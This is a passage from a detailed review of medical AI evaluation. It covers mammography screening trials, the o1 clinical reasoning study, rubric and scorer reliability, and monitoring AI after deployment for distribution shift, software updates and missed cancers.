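|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set the non-inferiority margin at 20% higher, so the result narrowly established non-inferiority but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. In absolute terms, the reduction was 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.70 to an increase of 0.28, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

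Lång and colleagues chose the margin by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload. A 20% increase would have meant about 19 more interval cancers among the women in the AI group, where radiologists ended up doing 44% fewer readings. They had also planned to test for superiority, but the trial was far too small to detect a 12% reduction. To have an 80% chance of detecting one, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group.

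The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, or 338 of 420 with AI support and 262 of 355 without it. Two random groups of the same size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance may explain some of that gap. The rest would reflect tumours that also existed in the control group but were still undiagnosed at the end of follow-up.

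If the control group had 65 such tumours, its true sensitivity was 262 out of 420, or 62%, and the trial understated the benefit of AI support. If the 65 extra cancers in the AI group were all harmless and are excluded, the AI group's sensitivity falls to 273 out of 355, or 77%. Its lead over the control group would then be only three percentage points and come entirely from having 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance.

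The results on false alarms are easier to interpret. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers and recalled only seven more healthy women (772 against 765). This ratio is much better than the Google AI's five false alarms per extra cancer, probably in part because radiologists filtered the AI's flags before recalling anyone.

Other ways of using AI may work less well. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which one reader with AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two readers did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that AI lowered recall rates in some programmes and raised them in others. It attributes the difference to where each programme set the threshold and how it handled disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and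 16 radiologists at a single centre, and the radiologists knew which group each woman was in.

### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

Detecting the 76 extra cancers was a benefit if earlier treatment helped the women, and a harm if the tumours would never have caused symptoms. Fifty-three were invasive and 23 were in situ. Compared with the control group, the AI group had 58 more invasive tumours no larger than 20 millimetres and 46 more invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. It had no more low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the type most likely to be harmless.

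*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, concludes that the small size and limited spread of the extra tumours suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". Overdiagnosed tumours also tend to be small and confined to the breast, which weakens this argument. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But the AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, compared with six in the control group. This type is aggressive, so finding it early is much more likely to benefit the patient.

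Interval cancers provide another check. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval is only about 37 fewer. So at least half of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until the next screening or later, and results from later rounds are needed to separate early detection from overdiagnosis. The AI group did have fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), as would be expected if dangerous tumours were detected earlier, but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

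## Judging diagnoses and treatment plans written by language models

When an AI flags a mammogram, researchers can check the flag against the woman's later diagnosis. A language model's answer is harder to check. For example, it may write that a patient with a skin infection probably has anthrax, but could have tularaemia or an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix*. Even if researchers know that the patient had *Erysipelothrix*, someone has to decide whether naming it as a less likely possibility counts as a correct answer.

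A treatment plan may have no known right answer. The patient received one treatment, and the records can't show how the alternatives would have turned out. Researchers therefore ask physicians what should have been done, but the physicians can all be wrong. In *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth*, John Lee (2026) gives the example of stomach ulcers, which doctors treated with acid blockers for years before they accepted that a bacterium was the cause. Under a marking scheme written by experts in 1980, an AI that prescribed antibiotics for ulcers would have lost points.

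Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians on both kinds of task. They tested o1-preview in five experiments and the later o1 in the sixth, which used real emergency patients. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. The first version of the paper (2024) had the title *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The version that *Science* published in April 2026 says instead that the AI "outperformed physician baselines".

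| Task | Cases | What counted as correct | Scorers' agreement (kappa) | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published case conferences | 143 | The published diagnosis | 0.66 | 78% listed it | Lower, on a subset of 101 |
| Emergency patients at triage | 76 | The final diagnosis, from the full record | 0.51 | 67% listed it or came very close | 55% and 50% |
| Written reasoning | 20 | A 10-point scale for explaining a diagnosis | 0.89 | 78 of 80 answers perfect | 28 of 80 |
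| Diagnostic vignettes | 6 | A 19-point marking scheme | 0.42 | Median 97% | Median 74% |
| Management plans | 5 | Marking schemes based on 25 physicians' views | 0.71 | Median 89% | Median 34% |
| Probability estimates | 5 | Ranges an expert panel drew from research | Not applicable | Similar to GPT-4 | Much more variable |

The score depended entirely on matching an established final diagnosis in only the first two tasks. The diagnostic vignettes also have an established diagnosis, but most of their points were for reasoning. Two physicians from the research team scored each set of written answers, but they scored AI and human answers together, without knowing which was which, only in the emergency experiment. In the other experiments, they scored the AI's answers, and the results for human physicians came from earlier studies.

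### Published cases with a known diagnosis

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes case conferences in which an expert works through a difficult real case before readers learn the diagnosis. The scorers compared o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses with the published diagnosis on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 (nothing close) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is on the list). For the skin infection above, which was one of these cases, o1-preview ranked anthrax first and *Erysipelothrix* third, and its list scored 5.

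Giving credit for the right diagnosis anywhere on the list is generous, since o1-preview listed it in 78% of the cases but ranked it first in only 52%. But on the 101 cases that physicians had attempted in an earlier study, o1-preview did better than the physicians on both measures. Both were judged against a diagnosis that neither had supplied, so this result supports the claim that the AI was better at these cases.

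The AI might have seen some of the published cases in training. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. The difference could be due to chance, so it isn't clear evidence of memorisation, but this comparison can't rule memorisation out.

### The emergency patients

The emergency experiment provides the best evidence. The researchers randomly selected patients admitted from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave o1 and two experienced internists the same text from each patient's record at three stages of care, and asked for up to five possible diagnoses. Software put all the lists into the same format, and two other internists scored them. The table uses the published percentages to calculate how many of the 76 patients had a list that included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

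| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| On admission to a ward | 62 | 60 | 53 |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages only.

Blinding seems to have worked fairly well. When asked whether a list came from a person or an AI, one scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. But the first scorer correctly identified the source of 15% of the lists, so nearly all of that scorer's guesses were right.

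In the 2024 version, which had 79 patients, two internists established the final diagnoses. They separately read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and settled disagreements in person. They then scored the lists themselves. Because they had information that o1 and the tested physicians lacked, such as later test results, the comparison could show either o1 or the physicians to be better. Having different people set the diagnoses and score the lists would still have been safer.

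The record also contains the treating doctors' opinions, which may have influenced the final diagnosis. By the time of admission, o1 and the tested physicians could read them, so a list that repeated those opinions had a good chance of matching the final diagnosis. This doesn't obviously favour either side, but it may help explain why o1's lead shrank as more of the record became available.

### Were these the right physicians and the right task?

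The study compared o1 with two internists, although many headlines reported that AI had beaten emergency doctors. As Panthagani (2026) points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, internists have less practice than emergency doctors at diagnosing patients from the little information available at triage. o1's lead disappeared at admission, when internists normally take over. Two physicians are also too few to show how o1 compares with internists in general.

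Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, also objects to the task. An emergency doctor first looks for conditions that could kill the patient. If a patient has chest pain, the doctor may fill the five places on the list with dangerous conditions and leave out heartburn, even if it is the most likely cause. The list would then score badly even though the doctor did the job well. Panthagani suggests counting how often each side misses a deadly diagnosis.

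Brodeur and colleagues similarly counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor "cannot miss" appeared on the list at first presentation, using 18 of the cases in the written-reasoning experiment. o1-preview typically included 92% of them, which was not significantly more than the physicians did. With so few cases, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

The researchers describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept, because emergency decisions often concern urgency and immediate treatment more than the final diagnosis. The AI read information that other people had gathered by talking to and examining the patient. According to NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, acknowledged that the AI probably wouldn't have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. In the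 Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that the study didn't analyse which patients the AI got wrong, so its errors could be concentrated among elderly people, for instance.

### Scores on a physicians' marking scheme

The AI's largest lead was on the management plans, where o1-preview scored 48 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources (95% confidence interval 38 to 59). In these cases, the model and the physicians had to say what to do next for a patient, and they earned points for each item that matched a rubric written by physicians.

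*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter responding to the study, argues that such a rubric favours long answers. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying, offered 19 points across 22 items. Ordering a CT scan of the abdomen earned one point, as did asking whether the patient could afford food. No points were deducted for unnecessary tests. A physician who ordered only the three most useful tests could therefore score far below an AI that listed everything.

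Length probably doesn't explain the whole lead. GPT-4, an older language model, scored only 42% on the same cases, not much more than the physicians' 34%. But different people scored the earlier answers, and the new scorers may have been more lenient. Researchers could check by having the same blinded scorers grade the earlier and new answers, cut to similar lengths, and deduct points for harmful or wasteful steps.

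On the diagnostic vignettes, naming the right disease earned at most two of the 19 points. Most of the rest were for listing alternatives and the evidence for and against them. o1-preview's lead of 20 percentage points over physicians could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 41. On the written-reasoning task, a well-explained diagnosis could earn a perfect score, and o1-preview earned perfect scores far more often than physicians did.

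In these three experiments, the AI satisfied physicians' criteria better than physicians did. This is weaker evidence of better care, because nobody checked whether patients treated according to the higher-scoring plans would have recovered more often. The probability estimates, however, were compared with reference ranges from published research. In a case of suspected heart disease, o1-preview's estimates of the chance of disease after a test result were much closer to the reference range than clinicians' estimates.

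Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with that of the *Science* study, found another reason for caution in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. They gave GPT-5 only the opening words of each case. It earned at least 80% of the available points on four of five management questions after reading no more than 50 tokens (about 40 words), and on three of those it needed only 10 tokens. Some of the questions themselves contained important details, but an answer that fits almost any patient with the same complaint can evidently score well.

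The case conferences were a more reliable test under stricter scoring. Given the same 50 tokens, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in its top ten for 42% of 50 recent cases, but in its top three for only 14%.

### When the scorers disagree

Physicians often disagree about how good an answer is, which limits how small a difference a study can detect. Lee describes a *Nature Medicine* study, published in June 2026, that compared general-purpose language models with specialised medical tools. Twelve clinicians rated answers to 100 real clinical questions on a four-point scale, with three rating each answer. Agreement between individual ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Agreement was much higher when the researchers reduced the ratings to acceptable or unacceptable.

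The effect is easiest to calculate for answers marked simply right or wrong. If the scorers make random mistakes and treat both sides alike, then:

Apparent lead = true lead × (1 − share of right answers rejected − share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose half the answers are right and each scorer misjudges 15% of them. Two scorers would agree on 74.5% of answers, for a kappa of 0.49. With one scorer per answer, a true lead of 10 percentage points would look like seven, and the study would need about twice as many cases to detect it as with perfect scoring. If kappa were 0.15, each scorer would misjudge about 31% of answers. The same lead would look like four points, and the study would need nearly seven times as many cases as with perfect scoring. Using several scorers per answer reduces the problem if they don't share the same mistakes.

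Clinicians agree more when the rating task is more specific. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians had an average kappa of 0.61 when judging whether answers were correct, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.21 when rating how difficult the questions were.

The two scorers in the emergency experiment gave the same Bond score to only 54% of the lists. Many of their disagreements were probably small, because Buckley and colleagues found that physicians scoring the emergency cases were within one point of each other 88% of the time. The scorers settled their differences by discussion. Any remaining random errors would have made o1's lead look smaller, so they can't explain it.

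A shared preference is more dangerous, because it can create a lead where none exists. If scorers accept 20% of the AI's wrong answers because they are well written, but only 5% of the physicians', an AI that is right half the time would be scored as right 60% of the time, and equally good physicians 52.5%. Converting all answers to the same plain format, as Brodeur and colleagues did with the emergency lists, removes some of the cues that trigger this preference.

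### Using a language model as the scorer

Because physicians' time is expensive, many studies now use a language model to score answers. Buckley and colleagues tested three leading models on answers that physicians had already scored. All three models scored the same answers with the same rubric, but on the diagnostic vignettes Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average of 74%, GPT-5 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 57%. This 17-point spread is almost as large as o1-preview's 20-point lead over physicians on this task.

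Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its scores fell within the permitted margin of the physicians' scores for 61% of the vignette answers, up from 46% before training. Physicians agreed with one another on 67% of the answers. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies, including the emergency experiment.

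This shows that a computer can apply a panel's standards consistently, which helps compare new models with old ones. It doesn't show that the standards are right. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits the panel's biases and doesn't judge the cases afresh. If the physicians would have marked down a treatment better than their own, a model trained to imitate them would too.

### Measuring a model against experts who disagree

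Some researchers avoid choosing one correct answer and ask whether the AI agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, did this with 360 conversations between a patient and a doctor, in which an expert or actor played the patient. Seven physicians still in specialist training and several language models read each conversation and suggested up to three diagnoses. In its simplest form, the measure is:

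Relative agreement = average agreement between the model and each expert / average agreement between pairs of experts

In one version of the measure, two sets of three diagnoses agree if they share at least one diagnosis. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.16, so it agreed with the physicians 16% more often than the physicians agreed with one another. Llama-405B scored 0.92.

A score near 1 is reasonable evidence that the model's answers fit in among the physicians'. A score above 1 could mean the model is more accurate than the physicians, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The model can also score above 1 by giving whatever answer most physicians would give, even when that answer is wrong. The table shows the score a model would get if each of the seven physicians gave one diagnosis and their diagnoses were split the same way in every case.

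| Physicians' answers | Model gives the right answer | Model repeats the majority's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 4 share a mistake | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 right, 6 share a mistake | 0.20 | 1.20 |

In the second row, the correct model agrees with one physician in seven (14%), while 15 of the 21 possible pairs of physicians agree with each other (71%). Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 0.20. A model always scores highest by giving the most popular answer, so it would lose points for correctly identifying something most physicians miss.

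Kopanichuk and colleagues also use a more lenient version, which divides the model's agreement with its closest expert by the agreement between the two experts who agree least. They consider a model that scores above 1 fit to join the group of experts. But one physician who often disagrees with the others can make it easier for every model to score above 1. When the researchers compared only first-choice diagnoses, all eight models did so, including three whose average agreement with the physicians was 12% lower than the physicians' agreement with each other.

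The software that decided whether two diagnoses matched made mistakes too. About 9% of the matches it reported were wrong. One published example of a match pairs pelvic inflammatory disease with interstitial cystitis, which are different conditions.

In half the conversations, the expert playing the patient acted out a disease chosen in advance. For those, the researchers could have directly tested whether the models or the physicians were more accurate by scoring both against the script.

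### Tests that could recognise a better answer

*Humanity's Next Medical Exam*, an editorial on how to evaluate medical AI that surpasses experts, proposes testing in simulated environments, among other methods. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, MedSP1000, from the scripts that medical schools give to actors who play patients. The AI has to gather information, plan treatment and adjust the plan as the patient's condition changes.

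*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* does something similar with 304 of the *New England Journal* case conferences. The AI or physician starts with a short summary and must ask for more information before settling on a diagnosis, which makes it harder to score well with a good first guess. Buckley and colleagues also recommend revealing a case gradually and giving credit for changing one's mind when new evidence justifies it.

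Such tests don't need experts' opinions to establish the diagnosis, because the script or the published case already contains it. Someone still has to judge whether the AI's wording matches that diagnosis, but this is a much narrower question than whether an answer is good. The simulation also has to supply believable results for medical tests the real patient never had.

Simulation works less well for judging treatment plans than for judging diagnoses. The simulator needs a patient response for each possible plan, and if experts wrote those responses, a plan can score well only if it fits what the experts believed. A simulator built in 1980 might have shown antibiotics having no effect on an ulcer. Responses based on trial results would be more trustworthy, but only for treatments that have already been tested.

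A randomised trial avoids the problem because nobody has to grade the AI's advice. Brodeur and colleagues call for such trials. Interviewed by Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Rodman said that the most obvious use for the technology is to warn doctors who may be heading towards a mistake. A trial of that use could count the patients who later turned out to have a serious condition their doctors had missed.

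In the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Spichak reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice, despite a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on whether the tools improve patients' outcomes.

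## What to check after the AI is shown to be more accurate

A study that finds an AI more accurate than experts reports an average for one set of patients, at one threshold and with one version of the software. A hospital that adopts the AI will have different patients and perhaps different scanners, and the developer will probably update the software. Even in the original study, the experts may have done better for some patients, which the average would not show.

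### Patients the AI cannot read

Accuracy figures describe only the cases that the AI processed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* reports on GEMINI, a study that added AI to routine screening in Aberdeen. Two people read each mammogram as usual. When the AI flagged a woman whom routine reading had cleared, senior readers reviewed her mammogram again. These reviews found 11 extra cancers among 10,889 women, or 1.0 per 1,000.

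That figure leaves out more than a third of the 17,153 women who could have benefited. The AI's rules excluded 1,260 mammograms, 10.4% of those available to it. Another 4,992 never reached the AI because of an IT fault that timed out a session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Across all 17,153 women, the gain was 0.64 cancers per 1,000. Fixing the timeout fault would raise the gain to about 0.9, but getting back to 1.0 would also require an AI that can read the excluded mammograms.

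In GEMINI, two human readers still read the scans that the AI couldn't. The danger is greater when staff rely on an AI without knowing its limits. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI moves urgent brain scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child arrives with bleeding in the brain, but the AI is designed only for adults and doesn't prioritise the scan. The radiographer notices the bleeding but says nothing, assuming that the AI will flag it, so the report comes hours late. In response, the hospital puts every child's head scan at the top of the list.

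### Groups with too few cancers

An AI can be more accurate than experts on average but less accurate for some groups of patients. In a British study, Kelly and colleagues compared the Google AI with the first reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density. They found no consistent disadvantage, but some groups were too small to show one.

Among women of mixed ethnicity, for example, only 21 of 1,132 had cancer. The AI detected one fewer of these cancers than the reader did, which made its sensitivity 4.8 percentage points lower. In the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, the AI's sensitivity was 7 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. The AI failed the non-inferiority test in both groups, but this means only that the study couldn't rule out a loss of more than five points.

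Kelly and colleagues estimate that researchers need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group to measure the difference to within five points. They say this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. But screening found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women in their study, so finding that many cancers would take about 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. Women of mixed ethnicity made up 1% of the study, so including enough of them would take a sample of about two million women or more.

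Counting cancers that appear later doesn't make the task easier. The margin of error in a paired comparison is roughly:

1.96 × √(share of cancers on which the AI and the reader disagree / number of cancers)

The study's confidence intervals suggest that the AI and the first reader disagreed on about a third of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months. Measuring the difference between them to within five points on that standard would take about 500 cancers per group, or nearly 30,000 examinations.

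No single hospital can collect this many cases for a small group, so services have to pool their data. They also have to record each patient's group, but Kelly and colleagues found that British screening services often don't record ethnicity. Researchers who test many groups should expect the AI to look worse in a few by chance, and check any such result on new patients before acting on it.

### Cancers that only people find

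An AI that replaces an expert will miss some cancers the expert would have found, even if it finds more cancers overall. In Kelly and colleagues' comparison of reading pairs, replacing the second reader with the AI added 231 cancer detections but lost 40, of which 35 were high-risk cancers.

The exchange is clearly favourable overall. The next step is to check whether the 40 cancers have something in common. If they are a random mixture, there is little to correct. But suppose 10% of all cancers in a programme show up only as specks of calcium. We would then expect four of the 40 to be of this kind, and finding 12 would be strong evidence of a blind spot. The developer could retrain the AI on such cases, and the hospital could warn its remaining readers to look for them.

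A programme can avoid the loss by keeping both human readers and adding the AI, as GEMINI did, but this takes more work. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had cleared, 12.4% of the total. Senior readers reviewed these cases and recalled 55 women to find the 11 cancers, so each cancer found took about 122 extra reviews. Sixty-three percent of the reviews took 30 seconds or less.

### New equipment and new patients

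A threshold that worked well in the original study can become unreliable if patients, equipment or practice later change (distribution shift).

Kelly and colleagues encountered this when they ran the AI at two London screening services from late 2023 to early 2024. It read 9,266 women's mammograms without affecting their care. The researchers had set the threshold using mammograms from about 2016. After about two weeks they saw that the AI was recalling far too many women, so they raised the threshold.

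| | Women the AI would recall | Women the first reader would recall |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

In the earlier study of archived mammograms, the AI had recalled one percentage point more women than the first reader. At the original threshold, it now recalled at least seven points more. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women, so nearly all the additional recalls were false alarms, and the AI's specificity was at least six points below the reader's. This gap exceeds the five-point margin the researchers had used to judge the AI non-inferior on the archived images.

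The AI still ranked breasts well by their likelihood of cancer. Its AUC for single breasts was 0.98, the same as on the old images with the same short follow-up. The problem was therefore mainly the threshold, which is easier to correct than a loss of accuracy. But the correction only partly worked. At Service 2, the AI's recall rate was still more than five percentage points above the first reader's, while the researchers had wanted a gap of at most two.

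Newer mammography machines probably explain part of the shift. In the archived images, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. The human readers had also become more specific since 2016, which widened the gap.

A change too small for people to notice can have the same effect. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, a study of about 56,000 examinations from the screening service that later hosted GEMINI, tested an earlier version of the same AI. At the developer's standard threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of women. The developer then set a threshold for the local machines, but the service had upgraded the software on most of them partway through the study period. The AI's monthly recall rate rose from 8–13% before the upgrade to 24–39% after it, while the first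 reader's rate hardly changed. Only separate thresholds for the old and new software brought the AI's overall rate down to 13.0%.

Schurz and colleagues deliberately created such mismatches to measure their effect. They set the thresholds of three commercial AI systems on one group of Swedish mammograms, applied those thresholds to another group, and compared the results with those from a correctly chosen threshold. The ranges below cover the three systems.

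| Mammograms used to set the threshold | Mammograms it was applied to | Change in cancers detected | Change in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips machines | GE machines | 13% to 33% lower | 39% to 78% lower |
| GE machines | Philips machines | 11% to 33% higher | 63% to 442% higher |
| Women with cancer aged 55 or under, and women without cancer over 55 | All women | 16% to 27% higher | 95% to 160% higher |
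| All except women with the densest breasts | All women | 6% to 7% higher | 27% to 35% higher |

A 442% increase means more than five times as many false positives. The opposite mismatch is harder to notice, because a service might welcome fewer false positives without realising that the AI was missing up to a third of the cancers it should have detected. The last row is also notable because women with the densest breasts made up only about 3% of those screened.

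When Schurz and colleagues applied a GE threshold to Philips images, false positives rose by 63% in one of the three AI systems and by more than 430% in the other two. A hospital therefore can't use results for another product to estimate the effect on its own AI. Even two regions that both used GE machines had significantly different results, perhaps because of different models and software versions.

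Such differences are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and dose levels. It didn't measure their effect on any AI. Schurz and colleagues advise recalibrating an AI after any change of screening equipment. The GEMINI researchers avoided the problem during their study by pausing changes to the machines, which a screening service can't do for long. The developer had recommended recalibrating the AI before the study began, but the researchers couldn't because of limited time and the approvals required.

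### New versions of the AI

Updating the AI can change its answers even when the images stay the same. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The MASAI trial used the older version, 1.7. The table shows how many cancers received the top score of 10.

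| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 | Gained the top score | Lost the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 screen-detected cancers | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The new version was better on average, with an AUC of 0.928 for all these cancers, compared with 0.908 for the old one. But it gave lower scores to 35 cancers that the old version had given the top score, including three screen-detected cancers that both radiologists had rated as at least moderately suspicious.

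The new version also gave the top score of 10 to more of the women without cancer whom radiologists had recalled, 31.4% compared with 25.2%. In a programme that sends everyone with a 10 to a second reader, as MASAI did, the update would change both the workload and the cancers found. It might improve the programme further, but the trial's results don't establish that.

Software updates can change measurements as well as detection. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit of software that measures small growths in the lung. The old and new versions counted different numbers of growths in 80% of scans. In about 20% of patients, their size measurements differed enough to change follow-up.

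A hospital can test an update before using it by running the old and new versions on the same archived images with known outcomes. It should check how many cancers the old version found and the new one misses, as well as the net gain, because a small net gain can hide large changes in both directions. The hospital also needs to know which version it is using. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required providers to keep a list of software that helps interpret X-rays and similar images, including the version in use.

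### Monitoring before outcomes are known

Patients' outcomes may not be known for years, so hospitals have to use other measures to watch for problems. Recall rate is the simplest. Kelly and colleagues used it to discover within weeks that their threshold was wrong, before they knew which women had cancer.

Monitoring the recall rate is a good way to detect a flood of false alarms but a poor way to detect missed cancers. In the archived British mammograms, the AI found 54.1% of cancers and recalled 6.5% of women. If its sensitivity had fallen to the first reader's 43.7% with no change in false alarms, it would have lost its whole advantage in sensitivity, but its recall rate would have fallen only to 6.3%, a drop hardly anyone would have noticed.

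Chance also makes weekly figures unreliable. If an AI normally recalls 6.5% of women and a service screens 1,000 a week, the weekly rate will fall between about 5% and 8% in 95% of weeks. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that sets limits around this normal variation. Staff investigate only when a result falls outside the limits. In this example, they would investigate a rate of 12% but not 7.5%.

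Hospitals can also track how often the AI and the radiologists disagree. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of an AI that looks for collapsed lungs. If its rate of disagreement with radiologists rose from 3% to 8% between two audits, the hospital could review the disagreements and monitor the AI more closely until it found the cause, which might be a change in the radiologists' readings. In London, both the AI's and the first readers' behaviour had changed since 2016, so a rise in disagreement alone wouldn't have shown which had become less accurate.

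The guidance also suggests starting in "shadow mode", in which the AI reads real patients' scans but doctors can't see its answers. Kelly and colleagues effectively did this in London, so the faulty threshold didn't cause any unnecessary recalls.

Monitoring is still poorly developed. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that hospitals often rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has deployed 17 of its own radiology algorithms. They found few published accounts of practical experience elsewhere.

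### Checking patients whom the AI cleared

If no person looks at the scans that an AI calls normal, there are no radiologists' readings to reveal its misses. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that this makes the usual audits of disagreements impossible, and propose that radiologists report a random selection of these scans. UK law doesn't yet allow an AI to report X-rays on its own.

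Random rereading is already used to check human reports. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* describes a system in England in which a second radiologist rereads 5% of the scans that the first judged to need no action. The programme wouldn't normally scan these patients again for two years.

The sample has to be large because misses are rare. If the AI misses disease in a share p of the patients it clears, the chance of finding no misses among n of them chosen at random is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if radiologists reread 3,000 randomly chosen cleared scans and find no misses, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate among cleared patients is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

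Even if very few of the scans the AI clears are misses, it may still miss many of the sick patients. If 1% of patients have the disease, the AI clears nearly everyone else, and 0.1% of the cleared scans are misses, then it misses about one sick patient in ten. To show that it misses fewer than one in 100, radiologists would have to reread about 30,000 cleared scans without finding a miss.

The calculation also assumes that the radiologists would recognise every miss. If they recognised only half, the upper limit would double to 0.2%. In the British study, about 0.85% of the women whom the AI cleared were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, so a random sample of 3,000 would have included about 25 such women. Radiologists rereading those mammograms might have found few of these cancers, since some tumours were not yet visible. The hospital should also follow the sampled patients for as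 long as the disease takes to appear.

### When an expert disagrees with the AI

An expert who is less accurate than the AI can still help find the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of scans and an expert about 90%, and each scan either shows the disease or doesn't. The table gives the results for 1,000 scans, first if their errors are independent and then if the expert is also wrong on most of the scans the AI gets wrong.

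| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 890 |
| Only the AI right | 95 | 60 |
| Only the expert right | 45 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 40 |

If the AI is 95% accurate, the expert is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 140 of 1,000 scans. The expert is right about roughly 45 of these, or 32%. Always using the expert's answer when they disagree lowers overall accuracy from 95% to 90%, whereas giving all 140 patients a definitive test raises it to 99.5%. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to do a further test, but not to overrule the AI.

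Shared errors make the expert much less useful. The AI and the expert now disagree on only 70 scans, and the expert is right about 10 of them, or 14%. Testing all 70 patients raises accuracy only to 96%, because they give the same wrong answer on 40 other scans, which nobody checks. Each correction takes seven tests instead of about three.

AI and experts can make the same errors because of the image as well as the training. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports a 2025 study in which the settings used to take a mammogram affected the performance of both AI and radiologists.

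The expert can't be right in most of these disagreements, however much the AI's and the expert's errors overlap. The AI gives 50 more correct answers than the expert, so the scans on which only the AI is right must outnumber those on which only the expert is right by 50. At best, the expert is right on 50 of 150 disagreements, or one third. When there are more than two possible answers, as with a list of diagnoses, the AI and the expert can also both be wrong when they disagree.

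These are averages over all disagreements, and the expert may do better on a recognisable kind of case. In GEMINI, senior readers dismissed 1,290 of the AI's extra flags. In 54% of these, they had looked at earlier mammograms, which the AI doesn't use, and seen no notable change. Such information could justify overruling the AI, but a hospital should check how often overruling it for this reason is correct. The outcomes of the women in GEMINI aren't yet known, and Warren and colleagues found that readers sometimes overrule correct AI recalls.

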